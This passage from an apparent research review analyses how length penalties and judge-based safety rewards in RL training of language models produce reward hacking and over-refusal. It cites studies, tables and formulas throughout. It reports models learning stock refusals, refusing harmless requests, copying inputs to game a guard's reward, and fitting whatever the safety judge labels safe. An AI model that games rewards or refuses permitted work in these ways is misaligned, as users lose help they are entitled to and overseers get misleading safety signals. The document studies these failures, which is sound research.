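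Safety may have risen with requested length for at least two reasons. Longer reasoning may help a small model notice that a request is harmful. The model may also have learned less about safety from prompts that asked for short reasoning, because a response that overshoots a short target can lose more reward for its length than it gains for being safe. Training runs with only one of the two terms would help separate these explanations, but the study has none. It also doesn't give the exact formula or the weights on the two terms, so readers can't calculate how often the length penalty outweighed the safety score.

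Two other gaps make the safety gain harder to interpret. The study didn't include harmless prompts in its tests, so the models may have become safer partly by refusing more of everything. Llama Guard 3 also supplied both the training reward and the test labels, so the models may partly have learned to produce whatever Llama Guard 3 labels safe. Testing with a judge that wasn't used in training would have shown how much of the gain was real.

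### Refusals of harmless requests

A larger study does test harmless requests, and it uses other scorers for most of its tests. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained four models from Microsoft and Alibaba as agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. Two of the four, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, are reasoning models. At each turn the agent plans, may write an explicit safety check, and then either calls a tool, answers or refuses. The reward for one attempt at a task is

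$$R = r_{\text{judge}} + r_{\text{format}} - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{L - 400}{400}\right)$$

where *L* is the number of tokens in a turn. The judge is GPT-4o, which compares each pair among four attempts at the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win counts 1 and a tie 0.5, so the judge's part of the reward runs from 0 to 3. The format part, worth up to 2, checks only that the output is well formed.

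Unlike the simple two-term reward, this one gives some credit for helpfulness, because the judge's instructions say that the agent should not refuse harmless tasks and that helping is better than refusing in borderline cases. One premise of the argument that a model will learn to refuse everything is that helpfulness earns nothing, and that premise does not hold here.

The table shows each model before and after training. The refusal rates come from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful task with a harmless one differing only in intent. The completion rates come from Agent Security Bench, whose scoring follows fixed rules.

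| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens per turn, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% | 44% → 85% | 1,172 → 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 34% → 39% | 98% → 98% | 84% → 79% | not given |
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% | 78% → 91% | 230 → 175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% | 90% → 84% | 124 → 182 |

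Both reasoning models refused more harmless tasks after training, by 5 and 10 percentage points, as the theory would predict. But the evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single training run. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B training six times with identical settings, the share of harmless tasks refused ranged from 8% to 31%, a spread much larger than either increase.

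Training had the opposite effect on Phi-4, which began very cautious. Its needless refusals fell by more than half, though it also became somewhat more willing to carry out harmful tasks. So a length penalty doesn't always increase over-refusal when the judge also marks down needless refusals. The smaller reasoning model had mixed results, refusing more harmless tasks on one benchmark but completing almost twice as many on the other.

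Agarwal and colleagues never trained without the length penalty, so how much it contributed is unknown. Its form suggests that it mattered mainly for the model that wrote long turns. A turn of 1,172 tokens loses 1.93, almost two-thirds of the judge's maximum score. A turn of 262 tokens loses nothing, and neither does a one-line refusal, so the penalty stops favouring refusals once the alternatives are also short. Qwen2.5-7B never wrote long turns, and its turns grew by about half during training. The paper doesn't explain how it combines penalties across turns. If it adds them, refusing early also avoids the penalties on later long turns, because a refusal ends the task.

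The 400-token allowance also limits the problem of uniform groups, in which length alone determines the update. During training, the share of pairs the judge called a tie rose from about 50% to 75%. If the judge's ties were consistent with one another, a group of four that was not fully tied could have at most three of its six pairs tied. An average of 75% would then mean that at least half the groups were fully tied. With the linear penalty from earlier sections, all of those groups would have pushed the model towards shorter output. With the allowance, they do so only when some turns exceed 400 tokens.

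The judge also contributed to needless refusals. In one training example, a user makes a harmless request for a summary of research on sound-wave therapy. The attempt that found and summarised a file on the subject scored 2.5. A refusal scored 2.0, higher than two attempts that gave general answers, despite the instruction to prefer helping. The safety score alone therefore favoured refusing over giving a mediocre answer. The choice of judge may matter too. Qwen2.5-7B refused 24% of harmless tasks after training with an open model, Kimi-K2, as judge, compared with 11% in one of the runs with GPT-4o. But refusal rates in the six GPT-4o runs went as high as 31%, so this single comparison doesn't establish a difference.

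### Paying for refusals by rule

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule instead of a judge, so the incentives can be calculated exactly. The models are versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which read images as well as text. Each prompt combines a picture and a question, and is labelled benign, risky or ambiguous. A pattern matcher decides whether the model refused by looking for phrases such as "I cannot".

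The simplest reward, R1, has payoffs that depend only on the label and whether the model refused. R2 changes these payoffs, halves them, and adds up to 3 points for using words that appear in a reference answer. Both rewards subtract 0.01 for every word in the response and 0.3 for heavy repetition, and add 0.1 for responses of more than five words. The table gives the payoffs after the halving for R2 but before the length penalty and the other additions.

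| Prompt | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

Yao and colleagues made R1 lopsided to encourage refusals. They trained with GRPO in groups of eight, then used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to identify responses that amounted to reward hacking. They instructed it to count needless refusals, stock refusals and generic answers as hacking, but not justified refusals of risky requests. Because this evaluator had no part in the training reward for these runs, the test is more independent than the one at Argonne.

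On clearly benign and clearly risky prompts, the share of responses that the evaluator marked as hacking was as follows.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2 | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less, as did models trained with the better reward. Both rewards have the same length penalty, so the gap between the rows comes from the changed payoffs and the reference answers. Adding ambiguous prompts to training and testing raised the hacking rates. With R1, for example, the 2B model's rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

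These rates alone don't show that reinforcement learning caused the hacking, because the models may have given some of the same bad responses before training. Yao and colleagues try to isolate the effect of training by looking only at prompts where the trained model's response earned a higher reward than the starting model's. In several settings, hacking was more common among these responses than overall. This suggests that training contributed to the hacking, but the starting model could also have been hacking on the same prompts.

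Comparing the trained models directly with the starting model is more convincing. After training on R1, the 2B model's average quality fell by 0.98 on a 10-point scale while its reward rose. At 32B, the evaluator rated 54.9% of responses as worse than before. With R2, average quality improved at every size, but 26.4% of the 32B model's responses still got worse.

Another version of the reward, R3, gives points for mentioning things visible in the image. When a keyword list checked these mentions, the hacking rate was 2 to 3 points higher than with R2 at each of the four sizes. Each difference is about as large as the sampling error on a test of 320 prompts, but all four are increases. Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword list with a vision-language model as judge, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether such a reward helps depends on how reliable the checker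 is. This may be right, but the keyword list was used on safety questions and the judge on questions about charts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checker from that of the task. It is only weak evidence that a language-model judge would have prevented hacking in the safety task.

### When the length term changes the choice

On a benign prompt, R1 gives an answer 3 points more than a refusal. The length penalty would cancel that lead only if the answer were 300 words longer than the refusal. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, which is usually fewer than 256 words, so the penalty could never make refusing a clearly benign prompt the better choice. On an ambiguous prompt, refusing already scores 1.5 points more than answering, and the gap grows to 2.5 points if the answer is 100 words longer than the refusal.

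This assumes that the model can tell which kind of prompt it has. The reward depends on the label, but the model sees only the image and the question. Suppose it thinks that a prompt is risky with probability *p* and otherwise benign, and that an answer would be *w* words longer than a refusal. Under R1, refusing then has the higher expected reward when

$$6p + 0.01\,w > 3\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{3 - 0.01\,w}{9}$$

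Without the length penalty, the model should refuse whenever the risk exceeds 33%. If an answer takes 100 more words than a refusal, the threshold drops to 22%. The length penalty therefore makes refusing score higher than answering on prompts that are probably harmless, but not on prompts the model classifies as harmless with certainty.

The same calculation applies to a model that can't distinguish the prompts at all. The training set for the main runs had 415 benign and 234 risky prompts, so 36% were risky. With that mixture, refusing everything earns about 0.25 more per prompt than answering everything, before counting length, and 1.25 more if answers are 100 words longer than refusals. Yao and colleagues also describe the mixture as 70% benign and 30% risky. Answering everything would then lead by 0.3 before counting length, and 30 extra words per answer would be enough to reverse the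 order. This may help explain why the smallest model, presumably the worst at telling the prompts apart, hacked the most under R1.

Under R2, the length penalty can matter even when the model knows the label, because the payoffs are smaller. Suppose that an answer to an ambiguous prompt uses a quarter of the words in the reference answer and a refusal uses a twentieth. The word bonus is 3 times the square root of that share, so the answer gets 1.5 and the refusal gets 0.67. Answering then leads by 1.18 in total, and refusing scores higher once the answer is 118 words longer than the refusal, which fits within the 256-token limit. For a benign prompt with the same shares, the answer would have to be 208 words longer, slightly more than 256 tokens usually hold.

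All of this is calculated from the published formulas. Yao and colleagues ran no training without the length penalty, so nobody has measured how much hacking the penalty added. Their models also wrote short answers with no long chain of thought. A reasoning model that could save 2,000 words by refusing would gain 20 points at the same rate per word, far more than any payoff in the table, so a developer would need a much smaller coefficient.

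The study also includes a stress test with a reward that directly favors one short refusal. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points. Any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. Responses longer than 15 words lost a further 0.5 for every five extra words. A helpful 100-word answer therefore scored −9.5, of which −8.5 was for length. The reward did not depend on whether the prompt was risky.

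The evaluator marked 48% to 53% of responses as hacking with GRPO, and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. With DAPO, a modification of GRPO, the rate was 67% for the 2B model but 45.5% for the 8B model. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its normalisation, which shrinks extreme rewards. This is plausible, but the same normalisation enlarges tiny gaps between rewards, so little can be inferred from the result about rewards with a small length penalty. The test shows that training can find and reinforce a stock refusal when the reward explicitly favours one, but not how often a real judge would create that incentive.

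### Does pressure for brevity make models less safe?

The evidence on safety is mixed. The most favourable result comes from *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model that handles text and images. In one training stage aimed at both safety and efficiency, the developers rewarded short correct answers on general questions and used separate judge models to score responses to prompts about safety and values. A model trained with the efficiency objective outperformed one trained without it on safety and value benchmarks by what the developers call "a notable margin".

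Of the six studies, only this one compares safety with and without pressure on length, and its result contradicts the expectation that shorter reasoning is less safe. However, that stage never applied both terms to the same prompt, so training did not favour the shortest of several equally safe responses to a harmful prompt. Any effect on safety had to carry over from shorter reasoning on general questions.

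The length pressure was also weak. The developers split the responses to each general question into a shorter and a longer half, then raised the advantages of the shorter half and lowered those of the longer half. If every response has a reward of 1, the change is 0.025 in each direction. They made this adjustment after calculating the advantages, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation could not enlarge it. They also reduced the reward for long correct answers, typically by no more than 10%.

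The developers attribute the improvement in safety to shorter chains of thought, which have fewer opportunities to include something harmful. They had found that the model's thinking was safe less often than its final answers. For supporting evidence, they looked at the points in a response where the model's internal state carried the most information about a safe reference answer. After efficiency training, words such as "Avoid" and "Remember" appeared more often at those points, and "However" and "But" less often. This change in vocabulary fits their explanation but doesn't show why the model became safer.

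The smaller reasoning model that Agarwal and colleagues trained almost stopped writing separate safety checks. Before training, it used an average of 88 tokens per turn on them in harmful tasks. Afterwards, it wrote them in only 0.1% of turns. It refused slightly more harmful tasks than before, even though the drop resembles the predicted loss of checks that add tokens. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it now did its safety reasoning within its ordinary chain of thought. Phi-4 adapted more usefully, cutting its safety checks from 37 tokens to 11 on harmless tasks and lengthening them from 57 to 81 on harmful ones. So a length penalty doesn't necessarily remove checks where they matter, at least when it applies only to long turns.

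Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, trained a guard model that reasons about a user's request, labels its risk and rewrites doubtful requests before another model answers them. The reward was the sum of five parts: a safety score that another guard model, WildGuard, gave the rewritten request; a score that favoured short rewrites and short replies; and scores for format, correct labels and the quality of the resulting answer. Outputs grew to 500–550 tokens during training without the length part, but stayed between 200 and 300 with it. The paper doesn't report how safe the model was without the length part, so the comparison shows only the length part's effect on length.

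Safety changed little overall. After reinforcement learning, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose from 2.8% to 3.6% for the 1.5B guard and from 4.6% to 5.4% for the 3B guard, and was almost unchanged for the 7B guard. Each increase is about eight more successes in 1,000 attempts, which covered 50 harmful prompts, each tried with five attack methods on four models. Llama Guard 3 scored the attempts, and a different judge was used in training.

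Over-refusal was not a problem in this system. The two larger guards rejected none of the harmless requests in the tests, and the smallest rejected 1.8%. The label part of the reward gives nothing for classifying a harmless request as completely harmful, so a guard that rejected everything would have lost reward on every harmless request.

Shen and colleagues ran into another shortcut. When many of the training requests were too hard to improve, the guard copied the original request. A copy of a harmless request is correctly formatted and safe, and it gets full marks for the length of the rewrite, so the guard could score well on these easy terms without improving the request. They addressed this by leaving requests that were too hard to improve out of the training data.

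*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of an efficiency term harming safety, though its term counts questions to the user, not tokens. In one example, a photograph shows bleach beside an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Using both products together would release chlorine gas, so the safe course is to ask whether the user means to use one or both. Cai and colleagues first tried rewards from earlier work on dialogue that penalize extra turns. They found that the penalty discouraged questions in exactly the cases where a wrong guess was dangerous.

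The revised reward gives the efficiency term a very small weight. An answer earns 1 point if GPT-4o-mini judges it safe and up to 0.2 for helpfulness. Refusing a harmless request loses 0.3, and each question the model asks subtracts 0.025, with at most three questions allowed. Leaving helpfulness aside, asking a question therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a safe answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. But in a group where all rollouts are equally safe and helpful, GRPO would enlarge even this small penalty. The finished system also uses a separate risk score to trigger questions.

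When the weight on needless refusals was close to the weight on safety, the model alternated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Cai and colleagues give no figures for this or for the loss of questions.

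## Experiments on the length penalty without a safety score

Studies that train on safety and brevity together rarely isolate the effect of the length penalty. Experiments in mathematics isolate it better, because researchers can check every answer and have trained many models with and without the penalty. In the most controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues trained one small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, with 11 different rewards and kept everything else the same: about 15,000 problems, GRPO with groups of 16, and 1,200 training steps. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, using 5,553 tokens on average.

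### Which length terms led to collapse

In the main series of runs, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. A second length term, weighted by β, applied only to wrong answers. The two runs with β = 0 differ only in their random seed. Each table cell shows accuracy on MATH-500 and mean token count.

| Step | β = 0, run A | β = 0, run B | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
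|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

At step 400, all five runs looked successful: accuracy was within 2 points of its starting value, and responses used 16% to 50% fewer tokens. By step 1,200, four of the runs had lost more than 20 points of accuracy.

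Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers leads to collapse however small its weight. They report that all eight runs with such a term collapsed, compared with one of six without it. They don't explain how these 14 runs relate to the 11 designs. The series in the table is weaker evidence, because if β made no difference and one of the five runs survived by chance, there would be a 40% chance that the survivor had β = 0.

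Run A also did worse than its MATH-500 score suggests. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder test, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, about the same as the collapsed models' final accuracy.

The reward formulas suggest a different cause. The β term, as printed, gives longer wrong answers a higher reward. Lee and colleagues also tested two other published designs. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and its accuracy fell to 55.8%. ReCut gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, so longer ones are penalized less, and its accuracy ended at 65.6%. Of the collapsed designs whose results the paper gives, only the plain linear penalty rewards wrong answers for being short, and it ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens.

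All of these designs give a higher reward to shorter *correct* answers. That could explain the result of run B, which had no length term on wrong answers. The brevity bonus also determines the whole update in groups that contain only correct answers. If the training problems were about as hard as MATH-500, at least 15% of groups at the start would be of this kind. The training code may use the opposite sign from the printed formula, in which case Lee and colleagues' explanation is stronger than it looks.

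*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports another case in which a correct-only reward did damage. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with Arora and Zanette's design, in which wrong answers earn nothing. With a length weight of only 0.01, the model scored 76.0% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% after ordinary GRPO. With a weight of 0.2, it scored 60.5%. Its score on the much harder AIME contest did not fall. The paper attributes this difference to the design's measuring length in units of the spread of lengths within each group of answers. On easy problems the answers all have similar lengths, so a difference of a few tokens changes the reward a lot. When asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one garbled line of working and gave the wrong answer.

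### A bad trade or a failure of training

A length penalty can lower accuracy by giving shorter, less accurate answers a higher reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example with Llama-3.2-1B and a penalty of 0.005 per token. In 50 steps, accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 53.9% to 35.6% and mean length fell from 78 tokens to 29. The average reward on those problems, accuracy minus penalty, rose from 0.15 to 0.21. With a small enough coefficient, the longer, more accurate answers would have earned the higher reward.

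The collapse under Lee and colleagues' linear penalty was different. By the same calculation, the average reward on MATH-500 rose from about 0.68 before training to 0.75 at step 400, then fell to 0.66 at step 1,200. GRPO can lower the average reward because it optimises advantages normalised within each group, which don't have to rise and fall with that average. A smaller coefficient is much less certain to prevent the collapse here.

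Length penalties also commonly have milder effects. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), a fixed length penalty lowered accuracy from about 82% to 74%, while a version that compared each response with others in its group kept accuracy at 82% and cut length from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing the whole response gave lower accuracy than penalizing individual reasoning steps, but it reports no collapse.

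### Easing off when accuracy falls

Lee and colleagues' remedy is Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), which gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It compares their length with a moving budget, set at 85% of the recent average for correct answers but never below 512 tokens. The bonus starts at 0.02. During training, it grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by more than 2 points over a 100-step window.

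After 1,200 steps, the ACOER model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than at the start. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens. Training on accuracy alone cut MATH-500 responses to 4,091 tokens, so the bonus accounts for a little over half of the saving there. Responses to the easiest problems shrank from 2,814 tokens to 603 with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

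These are good results, but they seem to come from one run. One of two runs with a fixed correct-only bonus also avoided the sharp drop on MATH-500, so a single success is weak evidence that ACOER is reliable. The paper gives no results for ACOER with any of its parts removed, so we can't tell which part helped. Changing the size of the bonus can't have helped in all-correct groups, because normalisation cancels the change there. Wang saw this in the household agents described earlier. In one run, the coefficient on the side reward fell gradually from 0.1 to about 0.07 by the time performance began to fall, and the run still collapsed.

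The ACOER formula is also undefined for correct answers more than 2% longer than the running average, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The code presumably sets some floor. If it gives no reward to any answer over budget, most long answers get the same reward, and ACOER behaves more like a fixed limit than a penalty that grows with length.

Stopping early would have given much of the same benefit. At step 400, ReCut was at 87.6% with 55% fewer tokens, and it collapsed only later. Repairing a model after it collapses may not work, since none of the interventions Wang tried restored a collapsed agent.

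### When one reward is much easier than the other

Liu and colleagues, who proposed normalising each reward separately (GDPO), tested it with the 4,000-token limit described earlier. They trained three models for 500 steps on competition mathematics, with equal rewards for a correct answer and for staying within the limit.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. The longest responses in each batch grew sharply at the same time, so this decline was not a collapse as defined here.

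The table gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO scored 2 to 6 points higher than GRPO and kept more responses within the length limit, but every trained model scored lower on AIME than it had before training. On easier tests, the trained models mostly matched or beat the originals, so the limit lowered scores mainly on the problems that need the most reasoning.

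Liu and colleagues then tried to make the 7B model prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length. Halving the weight made little difference. Clearly more AIME responses exceeded the limit only when the weight was 0.25.

Gating, which gives the length reward only to correct responses, worked better, but only with GDPO. It raised the GDPO model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, though 12.3% of its responses now exceeded the limit. Averaged over all five tests, gating raised GDPO from 68.9% to 70.3% and left GRPO at 68.3%. These results conflict with the small-scale training logs in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), where gating helped but separate normalisation didn't.

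Neither result provides much evidence about uniform groups. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which in its usual form discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so their runs may have left out the groups in which length pressure is strongest.

### Multiplying instead of adding

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes a method called GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), which multiplies the task reward *R* by a factor that falls with length:

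$$r = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the mean length in the group. A wrong answer has *R* = 0, so it gets no reward however short it is. In the paper's tests, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every weight tried.

The method also chooses α in a short trial at the start of training, using the criterion described earlier, which protects a top-scoring response of average length. It discards groups in which every response has the top score, because the criterion can fail there.

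On AIME 2024, GR³ raised a 7B model's score from 52.4% to 60.1% and cut its mean response length from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Ordinary GRPO reached 57.1% with a mean of 11,079 tokens. On a coding test, GR³ scored slightly lower than GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) but used about a third fewer tokens.

The chat experiments are closer to safety training because a learned reward model scored the responses. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the length of its responses. GR³ reached 92.8 with almost no change in length. The α chosen in the trial for chat was 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics. At that setting, a response twice the average length loses only about 0.13% of its reward relative to an average one. This weak penalty was enough to prevent the doubling, which is consistent with the earlier point that GRPO enlarges small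 differences when scores are close together. A developer using a judge that returns probabilities might need a coefficient this small, and the 0.3 common in mathematics could be far too large.

The same experiments are evidence against applying the length penalty only to responses whose graded score exceeds a threshold. Every threshold tried gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO and made responses shorter than the starting model's. The paper attributes this to the abrupt change in reward at the threshold.

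### Answers that shrink without any length penalty

A model may cut its reasoning short even without a length penalty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether content breaks a written policy. The prompt told the model to work through the policy step by step before giving a label, but the reward depended only on whether the label was correct. Explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 as the model learned to produce the label directly, and some said almost nothing before "True" or "False".

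The shorter explanations also scored better on factual accuracy. Liu, Lu and colleagues think this gain is largely illusory, because a checker has fewer chances to find an error in a text with fewer statements. A safety judge that reads the chain of thought may give short reasoning better scores for the same reason.

The experiments tested two remedies, a reward for reaching a target length and a language-model judge that scored the reasoning against a rubric. The length reward alone left Qwen3-8B's F1 score at 0.49, and adding the judge raised it to 0.61. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 with both. The margins of error are around ±0.1, so the individual changes are uncertain, but longer explanations alone evidently don't guarantee better decisions.

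At Zoom, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, saw a similar decline in a model that answers questions about images. They penalised wrong answers for being shorter than the shortest correct answer in the group, which kept lengths stable. This penalty is a continuous length term on wrong answers, the kind of term that Lee and colleagues identify as the cause of collapse. Like the printed β term, it rewards wrong answers for being longer. But Gulhane and Indurthi gave no bonus for short correct answers and didn't divide by the standard deviation, and either difference could explain why training stayed stable.

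The scoring criteria can also push length in the opposite direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, but grew without limit when a rubric rewarded individual reasoning steps and there was no length penalty. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives no credit for reasoning, so it is more like Meta's label reward than this rubric. Safety training would therefore probably shorten reasoning on prompts where the model can reach a safe answer without it, though these experiments don't test that.

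### Putting a safety score in place of correctness

The same cancellation occurs in safety training whenever all the scores in a group are equal. How a model would respond there to the pressure to shorten its responses can only be inferred, because a maths checker marks a refusal as wrong, whereas guard models nearly always accept one.

In mathematics, extremely short answers lose reward when they are wrong. With the linear penalty, average reward fell as the model collapsed, so a developer watching it could have seen the problem. If a model trained on a safety score and a length penalty collapsed into one-line refusals, it would keep its full safety score and receive a smaller length penalty, so its average reward would rise steadily.

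ACOER's safeguard, which reduces the brevity bonus when accuracy drops, would fail for the same reason. If a safety score replaced accuracy, more refusals would keep the score high, and the bonus would continue to grow up to its ceiling of 0.5. The safeguard would have to track something that refusals make worse, such as the share of harmless requests that the model answers properly.

Liu and colleagues' gate relies on correct answers being hard to produce, since a model has to solve the problem before it can collect the length reward. A safety gate lacks that property because a model can pass it by refusing requests needlessly.

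Multiplying the safety score by the length penalty doesn't solve the problem either. For the earlier group of three cake recipes and one 50-token refusal, all scored as fully safe, GR³'s formula with α = 0.33 gives the refusal an advantage of +1.68 and all three recipes negative advantages, much as the sum does. The full method avoids this by discarding the group, because every response has the top score. If the judge instead returned slightly different probabilities, such as 0.97 and 0.98, the method would keep the group.

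The most useful idea to borrow from these experiments is probably to discard every group whose safety scores are equal or nearly equal. This would remove most of the direct pressure to refuse harmless requests, because the responses to those requests all tend to be safe. It would also waste many responses, because such groups become common as the policy gets safer. And it may not be enough. When Wang discarded the groups in which every agent had failed, performance still ended 9.9 points below the baseline.

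The maths results may exaggerate the danger, because hard maths problems need long reasoning and the losses were largest on the hardest tests. Recognising a request for bomb-making instructions takes very little reasoning, so a model could lose most of its chain of thought and still refuse correctly. Disguised harmful requests are more like the hard maths problems, since recognising them takes more reasoning.

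## Experiments on judge-scored safety without a length penalty

Training on a safety score can make a model refuse too much even when the reward doesn't depend on length. The clearest example is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, where the Qwen team trained a small reasoning model on a guard model's verdicts. Other researchers have tested ways to keep a safety-trained model answering harmless requests, and several measured how much the training reduced reasoning ability.

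### A guard model's verdict as the whole reward

The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B only on harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, from the WildJailbreak dataset. Before training, the model answered each prompt eight times, and the team discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left about 13,700 training samples for thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought, and 6,700 for the mode without one. The team used GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt.

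The guard-only reward is the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, which is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the chain of thought *t* and the final answer *y* as safe, and 0 otherwise.

The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score *h* from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, and a penalty for refusing:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

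An unsafe response therefore earns at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, regardless of helpfulness score. The table shows the results in thinking mode. The safety and refusal rates come from WildGuard, which was not used in training.

| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | Untrained | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 59.0% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Responses that refuse | 6.5% | 95.2% | 6.2% |
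| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 65.6% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.4% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.9% | 53.1% | 51.2% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests, win rate) | 13.7% | 11.7% | 16.6% |

### How many of the refusals were mistakes

The refusal rate of 95.2% is high largely because the safety test consisted of 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. The Qwen team doesn't give a separate rate for the benign prompts.

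The overall refusal rate still sets a minimum for how many benign prompts the model refused. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model refused about 2,104 of them, including at least 104 of the 210 benign prompts, or half. By the same calculation, the 96.6% refusal rate in the mode without a chain of thought means that the model refused at least 135 benign prompts, or 64%. The true figures are probably higher, because these minimums assume that the model refused every harmful prompt.

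The untrained model seems not to have over-refused. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B the 210 benign prompts from WildJailbreak, and it refused none. They detected refusals with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, but that is very unlikely to explain the difference between refusing no benign prompts and refusing half. So the guard-only reward caused over-refusal, on prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts.

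Guard-only training did not make the model refuse everything. The model solved as many AIME problems as before, and its win rate on Arena-Hard fell by only 2 points. Refusing everything would maximise a guard-only reward, but the training included no maths problems, so the model was never rewarded for refusing one. It apparently learned to refuse prompts that resemble its training prompts.

The hybrid model's reward caps every refusal at −5, even a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. The highest-scoring response to such a prompt is therefore a safe reply that doesn't count as a refusal, such as one that explains the danger and suggests something legal. Nine in ten test prompts were harmful, so the model's 6.2% refusal rate mainly shows that it learned to reply this way. The rate is weak evidence of how the model handles harmless requests, because the roughly 137 refusals could include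 none of the benign prompts or more than half of them. A second judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, rated only 83.4% of the hybrid model's responses as safe.

### The cost in reasoning ability

AIME25 has only 30 problems. With one attempt at each, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 9 points. The Qwen team's published scores don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, so they must be averages over several attempts. Even with 16 attempts, the standard error could be about 2 points for each score and 3 for the difference between two scores. The guard-only model's gain of 0.7 points and the hybrid model's loss of 2.1 could therefore both be due to chance.

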